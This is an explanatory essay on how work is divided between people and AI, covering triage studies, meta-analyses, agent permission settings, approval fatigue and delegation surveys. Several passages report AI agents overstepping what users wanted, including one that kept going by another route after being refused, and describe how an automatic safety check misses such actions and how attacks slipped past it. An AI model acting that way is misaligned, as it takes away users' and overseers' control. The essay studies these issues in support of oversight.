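Their main example translates easily to the complaints office. Suppose the handler knows only what the customer wrote, and the AI knows only what the courier recorded. The table gives the correct refund in pounds for each of 16 equally common situations:

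| The customer... | Late | Left with a neighbour | Lost | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed it for a birthday | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Was at home all day | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Had cancelled the order | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Paid for express delivery | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty for a wrong refund is the square of the error, so an error of £10 gives a penalty of 100. Under this penalty, the best guess is the average of the possible refunds. The handler can get the refund exactly right for cancelled orders, which always get £40, but their best guess for the other three kinds of message is £12.

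A designer who ignored delegation would have the AI pay the average of each column: £14 for late parcels, £12 for parcels left with a neighbour, £40 for lost parcels and £10 for parcels that arrived on time. The handler would then sensibly keep the cancelled orders and delegate the rest, and the average penalty for the handler and the AI together would be 54.5.

But cancelled orders, which the AI never receives, inflate three of those averages. If the designer leaves these orders out, the AI's average penalties become £5.33, £2.67, £40 and £0, and the team's average penalty falls to 5.3, about a tenth of what it was.

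| Design of the AI | Average penalty if the AI works alone | Average penalty with the handler |
|---|---|---|
| For all complaints | 202 | 54.5 |
| For the complaints it will receive | 268 | 5.3 |

The AI that works better as part of the team performs worse by itself, so a manager who tested the two products on a sample of all complaints would buy the wrong one. Greenwood and colleagues show that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

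The designer must choose which categories the AI should serve and which it should leave to the person. Each choice changes what the best AI would do, which in turn changes what people want to delegate. With four kinds of message there are 16 possible sets to compare, but with 20 there are over a million. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that solves every large instance quickly. They also find fast methods for some cases, such as when the person or the AI has access to only a few features.

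One shortcut is to release an AI, see which cases people delegate to it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. In simulations, this often worked quite well but didn't always find the best design. For instance, if an early version handles birthday complaints badly, people may never delegate any to it, so the designer never finds out that a different version could have handled them well.

The model assumes that people know, for each category, whether they or the machine will do better. Participants in Fügener and colleagues' study were poor at judging this. Handlers who see the outcomes of thousands of refunds might learn it, but a designer who relies on them to keep the cancelled orders for themselves should check that they have learned it, because the specialised AI would pay many of those customers nothing.

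### Breast screening in Sweden

A much larger test of sorting cases by an AI's score comes from mammography, the X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this double reading or to screening with AI support.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI's score therefore determined how many radiologists read each woman's images, but at least one radiologist read every examination.

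Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* and counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round.

| Outcome | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
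| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but doesn't establish a reduction.

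Sorting probably accounts for nearly all of the reduction in readings, but the extra cancers found can't be credited to sorting alone. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to turn on after their own first look. They could also see the risk scores and were told to call back women in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Separating the effects would require a trial of sorting without the marks.

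The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but led to only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them sooner may have saved lives, or some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were invasive and that the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase, which makes early detection the more likely explanation for many of them. Longer follow-up would help settle this.

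Sorting can only be as accurate as the score it relies on. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers detected by screening, but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected by screening, but the share of interval cancers barely changed. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had only one reader. However, the two readers in ordinary screening had either missed these cancers too or could not yet have seen them.

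The complaints office could apply the same principle without letting the AI pay any refunds. If two people currently check every large refund, the AI could score each one for risk, and the second person could check only the riskiest tenth.

### What the pooled experiments show

These successes are not typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

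Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that second comparison. The rest don't show whether the person contributed anything the AI couldn't have done alone. A company that tests an AI tool by comparing staff with and without it can't tell this either.

The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found losses in tasks that involved making decisions, gains in tasks that involved creating content, and no clear overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

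One reason for the losses is that in many experiments the AI advises on every case and the person makes the final decision. A person who is weaker than the AI overall then has many chances to overrule a correct answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Campagner and colleagues found the opposite problem in clinical data, which they call a "dominance trap", where a much stronger AI led people to correct fewer of its errors.

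Dividing the work seems to help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better relative to people alone (p = 0.005), and relative to the better of the person and the AI (p = 0.031), when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. Combinations that divide the work may also do better than other combinations without doing better than the AI alone.

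The averages cover very different tasks and AI systems, so they don't contradict the experiments in which an AI delegated successfully. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI found no wrong figures in another 30 papers. Some errors probably remain among the 420 papers, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to reverse either main result.

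The gain from a split also depends on how good the AI is. Fügener and colleagues used an image classifier that was only five points better than the average person, so people could still help with many images. In the 100-refund example, the ideal split makes 4.5 more correct decisions than the AI alone, all of them in the unusual cases. If a new version of the AI were right about 70% of those cases instead of 60%, the gain would shrink to 1.5. At 75%, having the handler decide any of them would no longer improve accuracy.

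## What people hand to AI agents and what they review

Deciding on a refund or reading a mammogram takes a single judgment, so the main question is who should make it. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to fulfil one request, so the person making the request has to decide how detailed to make the instructions, what the agent may do without asking, and which parts of its work to review.

### Goals, plans, actions and results

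Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty, and the complaints handler asks an agent to refund everyone who bought one. The handler can direct or check its work at four sizes of unit:

| Unit | In the kettle example | An error the handler could catch | An error they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Refund everyone who bought a kettle from the faulty batch" | The goal leaves out people who got one as a replacement | Anything the agent does later |
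| Plan | Find the orders, remove any already refunded, pay the rest, email the customers | The plan forgets people who paid by gift card | The agent searches for the wrong batch number |
| Action | Pay £25 for order 4417 | The amount is £250 | The kettle in order 4417 came from another batch |
| Finished result | A list of the refunds paid | The list has 240 refunds, but the shop sold only 212 of these kettles | The agent also emailed 900 people who had bought other kettles |

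Reviewing work in smaller units doesn't always catch more mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command, such as the wrong batch number for a set of payments. Approving the payments one at a time might also miss that mistake, because each payment would look fine on its own. Checking the result would catch more, but only after the money had been sent.

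Users can also step in while the agent works. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends letting them preview plans, confirm risky steps, and pause the agent or take over. It also recommends that agents, where possible, take actions people can undo, such as saving a draft instead of sending it.

Operators of the Playbook could also choose the unit of work to delegate, but only from tasks designers had defined in advance. An agent decides many of its steps as it works, so developers can't list them all beforehand. They therefore give users settings that determine which kinds of action need approval.

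### Permission settings

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, offers a typical range of settings:

| Setting | What the agent may do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Nothing that changes files or runs commands until the user agrees | Constant interruptions |
| Allow-list | Anything the user's rules cover, such as running a tool that tidies code | A broad rule can let almost anything through |
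| Sandbox | Anything inside a sealed-off part of the computer | Tasks that need other systems require extra set-up |
| Automatic check | Anything that a second AI model doesn't block | The second model makes mistakes |
| Full permission | Anything | Nobody checks an action before the agent takes it |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the automatic check, which works like this:

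1. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do those that the user's narrower rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. For everything else, a second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking.
4. If it would block the action, it looks again and reasons about it more carefully.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

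The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's excuses can't affect its decision. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%.

But the full check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" work doesn't give permission to overwrite its history.

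Other companies combine these settings. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it uses sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let a person change the details of a proposed action, which is more useful than only approving or rejecting it when, for example, a refund is right but the amount is wrong.

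Refusing an agent's action doesn't always enforce the limit a person has in mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a programmer's account of refusing several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Similarly, a handler who refuses a £40 refund might mean that the amount is too high or that this customer should get no refund, and clicking "deny" doesn't tell the agent which.

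### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and attributed each one to the user or the agent. It also sorted the decisions into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

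Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The agent took about eight actions per instruction when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These percentages count decisions but don't measure how much each one mattered or how closely users reviewed the agent's work. A user who reads every line of the agent's code and changes nothing is counted as making no execution decisions, just like a user who never looks at the code.

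The agent did more per instruction for users with more expertise in the task. Each instruction typically led to five actions in sessions with novices and twelve in sessions with experts. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce counts as an expert here.

Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the AI model, Anthropic found that each step up a five-level expertise scale came with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

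Sessions with more expert users also succeeded more often. Among novices' sessions, 15% ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. However, the ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A competent person could therefore be rated a novice because the session went badly.

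### How supervision changes with experience

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, looked at how people supervise the agent as they get used to it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

But experienced users also interrupted more. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, people with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one instruction and the work that follows it), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

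Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The second approach makes sense for someone who has learned where the agent tends to fail. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* questions this explanation, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

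Longer turns could also explain the increase. If a new user's turn contained five actions and an experienced user's contained ten, these rates would mean that the new user interrupted once per 100 actions and the experienced user slightly less often, at 0.9 times. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that, as tasks got more complex, the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When the agent asks a good question, the user doesn't have to watch for that problem, but the agent can only ask about problems it recognises.

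### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions pay less attention to each one, an effect researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named it a core vulnerability in their contributions to the *Singapore Consensus*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove they were careless, because someone who reads every command carefully should approve 99% of them if 99% are safe.

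How often people avoid permission prompts is stronger evidence that they find them a burden. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point given the agent full permission or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with full permission.

Salerno and colleagues found a similar pattern among people outside the company. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

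Nearly all the practitioners were more willing to let an agent read than to let it make changes, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may be more careful in a survey than at work. Still, they suggest that people have sensible priorities, though a long stream of routine requests makes those priorities harder to act on.

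### People against the automatic check

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with the agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

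| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a human reviewer and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. In this test, human review added almost nothing, even on the commands that the check missed.

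Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because most testers missed the command even near the start. Some may already have had the habit of clicking "approve". Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through them fastest.

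The testers had less reason to be careful than people at work. They weren't using their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer with a year's work on the same computer would probably check commands more carefully, but might also have approved thousands of safe commands that month and become less careful.

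Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous. An automatic check should do well on obvious dangers, and the earlier result on 52 real actions shows that it misses subtler ones more often. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had used some of the attacks in that figure to make the improvements.

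The company also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, though, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the comparison if the systems flag minor problems more often under one setting than the other.

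Even allowing for these doubts, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that manual approval doesn't look good for routine work. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. At the testers' rate, a person who answers all of them stops one or two of the ten. At the rates from Anthropic's tests, the automatic check stops about nine and wrongly blocks about 40 harmless requests. A person who reviews only the blocked requests has about 49 to read and has time to think about each one.

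Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Does it work better to review plans?

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the two rates aren't directly comparable.

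A plan covers many actions, so it gives people more to object to. If someone has a 3% chance of rejecting each action, independently of the others, the chance that they reject at least one of 16 is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

A plan that covered 16 actions could have a rejection rate of 39% even if people looked at plans no more carefully than at single actions. People may also reject a good plan because they have changed their minds or left something out of the request. To show that reviewing plans catches more errors than reviewing single actions, researchers would have to put known errors into plans and count how many of those errors people find.

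*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came close to this in an independent experiment. In it, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, three of which started with a flawed plan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

Editing helped with one of the flawed plans, in which the agent had put two currency transactions into a single step and would have carried out only one. Nobody got the right result without editing, while 10% to 13% did with editing. But editing made all three correct plans worse on average. In an alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own and 75% of the time when people edited its plan and then left it to run.

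People also had trouble recognising flawed plans. Among those who saw a flawed plan but couldn't edit it, only 3% to 21% said they didn't trust it, depending on the task and the group. Their trust wasn't always misplaced, since the agent completed a credit card task correctly 78% of the time on its own despite flaws in the plan.

Checking individual steps helped most when the plan was fine but the agent made a bad choice while following it. In a task about a trip to Japan, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and checking its steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people who could intervene in both the planning and the execution succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the agent alone, and they reported a higher workload.

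The agent used GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, so the success rates are out of date, but people may still have trouble judging plausible plans. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot. More of its plans are also correct to begin with, so someone who edits them has more chances to introduce errors.

A person can also check at points between the plan and the result. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people tried an agent that asked for confirmation partway through a task. They finished 13.5% faster than when they could confirm only at the end, and 81% preferred confirming partway. An early mistake can ruin everything that follows, so if an agent goes wrong in the fifth minute of a 20-minute task, a check after ten minutes saves ten minutes of useless work.

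Checking only the finished result is also difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify an agent's work from a record of its actions. Users had to find the assumptions agents had made, and their ideas of a correct answer changed as they went along. For example, a handler might ask for "recent complaints" and only realise on seeing the list that the agent took this to mean the last seven days.

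Even when a user finds a mistake, the agent may not fix it. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

### Setting rules in advance

Users can also avoid constant requests by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such limits save the user's attention for decisions that need human judgment.

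In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of these went beyond what the task required, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

In one group, people approved each action themselves. In a second, a model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the person. In a third, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

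| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unnecessary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions, although after correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from those who reviewed each action was statistically reliable. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent reached them. They then approved 67% of the unnecessary actions the agent asked about, compared with 40% among those who reviewed each action.

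Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they saw fewer requests. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. Every action that read private information was unnecessary, so "never" would have been an easy choice for those actions, yet only 10 of the 35 people in this group chose it.

The automatic review worked better than its result suggests, because the model sent all seven unnecessary actions to a person for approval, along with three necessary ones. But people approved 46% of the unnecessary ones. Sending people a short list of doubtful actions therefore helps only if they are willing to refuse some.

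People in this experiment caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They read descriptions in plain language, the session lasted only about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unnecessary. Some of the unnecessary actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport, which most people were happy to allow. The two results measure different things, but they suggest that how well people review requests depends heavily on the number and clarity of the requests.

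### How much to delegate

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, offer a more systematic way to decide how much freedom an agent should have. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics of a task. These six bear most directly on how closely a person should check it:

- Verifiability: how easily someone can check the result.
- Reversibility: how far they can undo it.
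- Criticality: how much harm a failure would do.
- Uncertainty: how unclear the situation is, or how likely the agent is to succeed.
- Subjectivity: how far success depends on taste or preference.
- Contextuality: how much background the agent needs, including sensitive information.

Tomašev and colleagues would give an agent standing permission for routine tasks that do little harm and are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. They would delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome. If nobody can, the person should split the task until someone can verify each part. Some short, simple tasks fall below a "complexity floor", where arranging and checking the delegation takes more effort than the task is worth.

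Here is how this might work for three tasks in the complaints office:

| | Sorting last year's 3,000 complaints by cause | Refunding buyers of the faulty kettle | Replying to a customer whose child the kettle burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the handler check the result? | Yes, from a sample | Yes, against the sales records | Only partly, because much depends on tone and legal judgment |
| Can they undo it? | Yes, by deleting the labels | Not easily, once customers have the money | No |
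| How bad is a failure? | A misleading report | Thousands of pounds lost | More distress, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| What the agent does | The whole task | Makes the list, then pays after approval | Finds the order and the safety records |
| What the handler reviews | A random sample of the labels | The list and the total, before any payment | The records, before writing the reply |

The handler can give the agent the goal of sorting and let it work unsupervised. If they then check 100 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the labels are wrong.

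Reviewing the list of orders to refund is better than reviewing the 212 payments separately. The handler can compare the number of orders on the list with the number of kettles sold and look up a few of the orders. The shop can also allow the agent to refund only the orders on the list, at £25 each, and only that afternoon, so the most it could pay out by mistake is £5,300.

The reply to the injured child's parent scores badly on nearly every criterion. The agent can still save the handler half an hour of searching by finding the records, which the handler can check against the originals.

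These criteria can conflict. An error that is easy to reverse can stay in place for years if nobody notices it, so reversibility helps little without some way to check. Splitting a task until each part can be verified also creates more checks, which can bring back approval fatigue. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this risk and want systems to require more thought from people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. The overall result can also be wrong even when each part is correct, as when the agent makes every payment accurately but to buyers from the wrong batch.

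Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested their proposed framework, and much of it concerns future markets in which agents hire one another. It also has no formula for weighing one characteristic against another. An office could still use it as a checklist before giving an agent a new kind of work. Just asking whether anyone could tell if the result was wrong would rule out some bad ideas.

### What workplaces allow

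Most workplaces still supervise agents fairly closely. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year. But 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said agents cannot make system changes without approval. Their most common concern was accuracy, which 82% mentioned.

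These answers could be consistent with the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with full permission, though the two seem to conflict. The surveys cover different people, and someone can give an agent full permission for an hour and still correct its work afterwards. "Human intervention" could also mean anything from rewriting the code to clicking "approve" without reading it.

Strict rules can also push people to get around them. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic check because its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were turning them off altogether. Garner Health, another customer, made the check the default for all 550 employees.

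An employer who requires human approval for every change may therefore know very little about how much reviewing staff actually do. The employer could find out by copying Anthropic's test and occasionally showing staff a harmless fake request that nobody should approve. If most people approve it, asking them about fewer actions would work better than reminding them to be careful.

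## Who should choose the division of work

Even if a shop finds that its AI writes better letters to customers than its complaints handler does, whether the handler may keep writing them depends on who has the right to decide. A patient can refuse a treatment that every doctor recommends, because the right to choose doesn't depend on choosing well. Similarly, the handler may know better than the owner which refunds to automate, but the decision is the owner's because the money is too.

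Workers, employers and developers each control part of the division of work. The complaints handler decides from hour to hour what to hand over. The employer decides which tools the handler may or must use, and how many complaints the handler is expected to deal with in a day. The developer decides what the AI does when nobody changes the settings. Someone booking a holiday has no employer and bears most of the consequences, so letting people choose for themselves is much easier to defend at home than at work.

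### What people say they want

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of each task respondents would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

Of the 2,601 answers, 16% were "none", 18% "a little", 26% "a moderate amount", 26% "a lot" and 15% "the entire amount". The answers varied between areas of life:

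| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) | "None" | "The entire amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The average for work was 1.96, almost exactly "a moderate amount". But averages are a poor guide here, because in personal finance people chose "none" and "the entire amount" about equally often, and the average falls between them. A developer who built one product for the average user would disappoint many people at both ends, which is a practical reason to let users choose.

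Wheeler and colleagues argue that the amount of work the AI does is only one part of delegation. They distinguish:

- Execution: how much of the task the AI carries out.
- Collaboration: how far the person stays involved.
- Leadership: how far the AI directs the work.
- Authority: whether the person can approve, review or overrule important actions.

In the complaints office, the AI could write a whole apology (high execution), following the handler's outline (low leadership) and using facts the handler supplies during the writing (high collaboration). It would then wait for the handler to send the apology, so authority stays with the handler.

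On five-point scales, respondents rated the need for collaboration at 3.24 on average and how much they wanted the AI to lead at 2.65. They trusted a human worker (3.41) and a team of a person and an AI (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02). The collaboration question asked how much involvement the task would need, not how much people wanted, so someone who wants to hand off their tax return may still think it needs their involvement.

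The survey did not measure authority on a separate scale. The evidence comes from written answers about how the AI should do the task, and only people who wanted some automation gave them. People asked for help or collaboration in 66% of the usable answers, asked the AI to do the work itself in 48%, and asked for both in 26%. One respondent wanted an agent to find a time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

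Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. That may be right, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the power to overrule. This doesn't show that the other 91% would give these up, because people may not mention what they take for granted, so it would have been better to ask them directly.

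Trust was the factor most closely linked to wanting more automation. After adjustment for other factors, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI, and 0.08 points less for each extra point of worry about a less fulfilling life. Across the full scale, these differences come to about 1.9 points for trust and 0.3 points for worry about fulfilment.

Worry about privacy showed no independent link with automation. This is only weak evidence that people don't care about privacy, because the model also controlled for trust. Someone who expects an agent to pass on their bank details probably trusts it less, and that effect would appear in the model as an effect of trust.

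Most of the respondents (62%) had a positive attitude towards AI, so the wider public may want less automation than they did.

### What workers want, and what experts think they need

For the Stanford study *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate each task and, on the Human Agency Scale, how much human involvement they wanted. The scale runs from 1, where the AI does the whole task alone, through 3, an equal partnership, to 5, where the task depends on a person throughout. Unlike in Sheridan and Verplank's levels, a higher number means a larger role for the person. The study also had 52 AI experts judge what agents could do.

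In Wheeler and colleagues' summary of the results, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI across the 844 tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than the experts considered technically necessary.

The experts were judging what the technology required, while the workers were saying what they wanted, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the workers misjudged AI. A handler may want to keep writing letters that an AI could write alone, because they enjoy it, want to stay in practice, or want to keep their job. Those are reasons to give the handler a say, but they don't show that this will improve the letters.

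Agents have improved a lot since 2025, so experts would probably now consider people unnecessary for more of these tasks. Unless workers' views have shifted as much, the gap has grown.

### Preferences, behaviour and long-term interests

Surveys record what people say they want, which may differ from what they do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52% of conversations with Claude in November 2025 were "augmentation", in which the user works with the AI instead of handing the task over. That looks like the partnership workers said they preferred.

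Anthropic reported in its 2025 Economic Index that when businesses build Claude into their own software, 77% of uses follow a pattern of automation, compared with about 50% among people using the Claude website or app. People in a conversation with Claude can decide each time how much to hand over, whereas someone has usually made that decision beforehand in a company's software, and the staff it affects may have had no say. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who chooses, because businesses use Claude in their software more for coding and office work, and they are most likely to write software for tasks they already want to automate.

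Behaviour is also an imperfect record of preferences. A handler who gives the AI all hundred messages before noon may be doing so only because of a deadline. Someone who never changes a default may not know that they can. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) takes a more direct approach than a survey, using an interface that lets people either perform an operation themselves or pass it to an agent. Researchers can then see whether people treat a harmless search differently from a deletion, though they still learn only what someone chose at that moment.

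A person's long-term interests can differ from both what they say they want and what they do. The handler may say they want the AI to write every letter, let it do so, and regret it two years later when they apply for a job that involves writing. The evidence on loss of skill is too mixed to show how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, through job changes, and ask which tasks they wish they had kept doing themselves.

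### Who starts the delegation

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) describes research by Adam and colleagues that compared delegation started by the user with delegation started by the system. Users felt more in control and more satisfied when they started it themselves. Delegation started by the system could provoke reactance, which is resistance to losing one's freedom to choose.

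The people who labelled images for Hemmer and colleagues didn't seem to mind that an AI had chosen which images they got. However, they had no prior claim to the images it kept, whereas a handler whose letters go to the AI loses part of a job they already had.

Employers can also take the choice away by forbidding AI. Afiouni and Pinsonneault (2026) argue in *A Human-in-Control Model* that limits on delegation can disrupt people's work too, because workers who want to delegate feel deprived.

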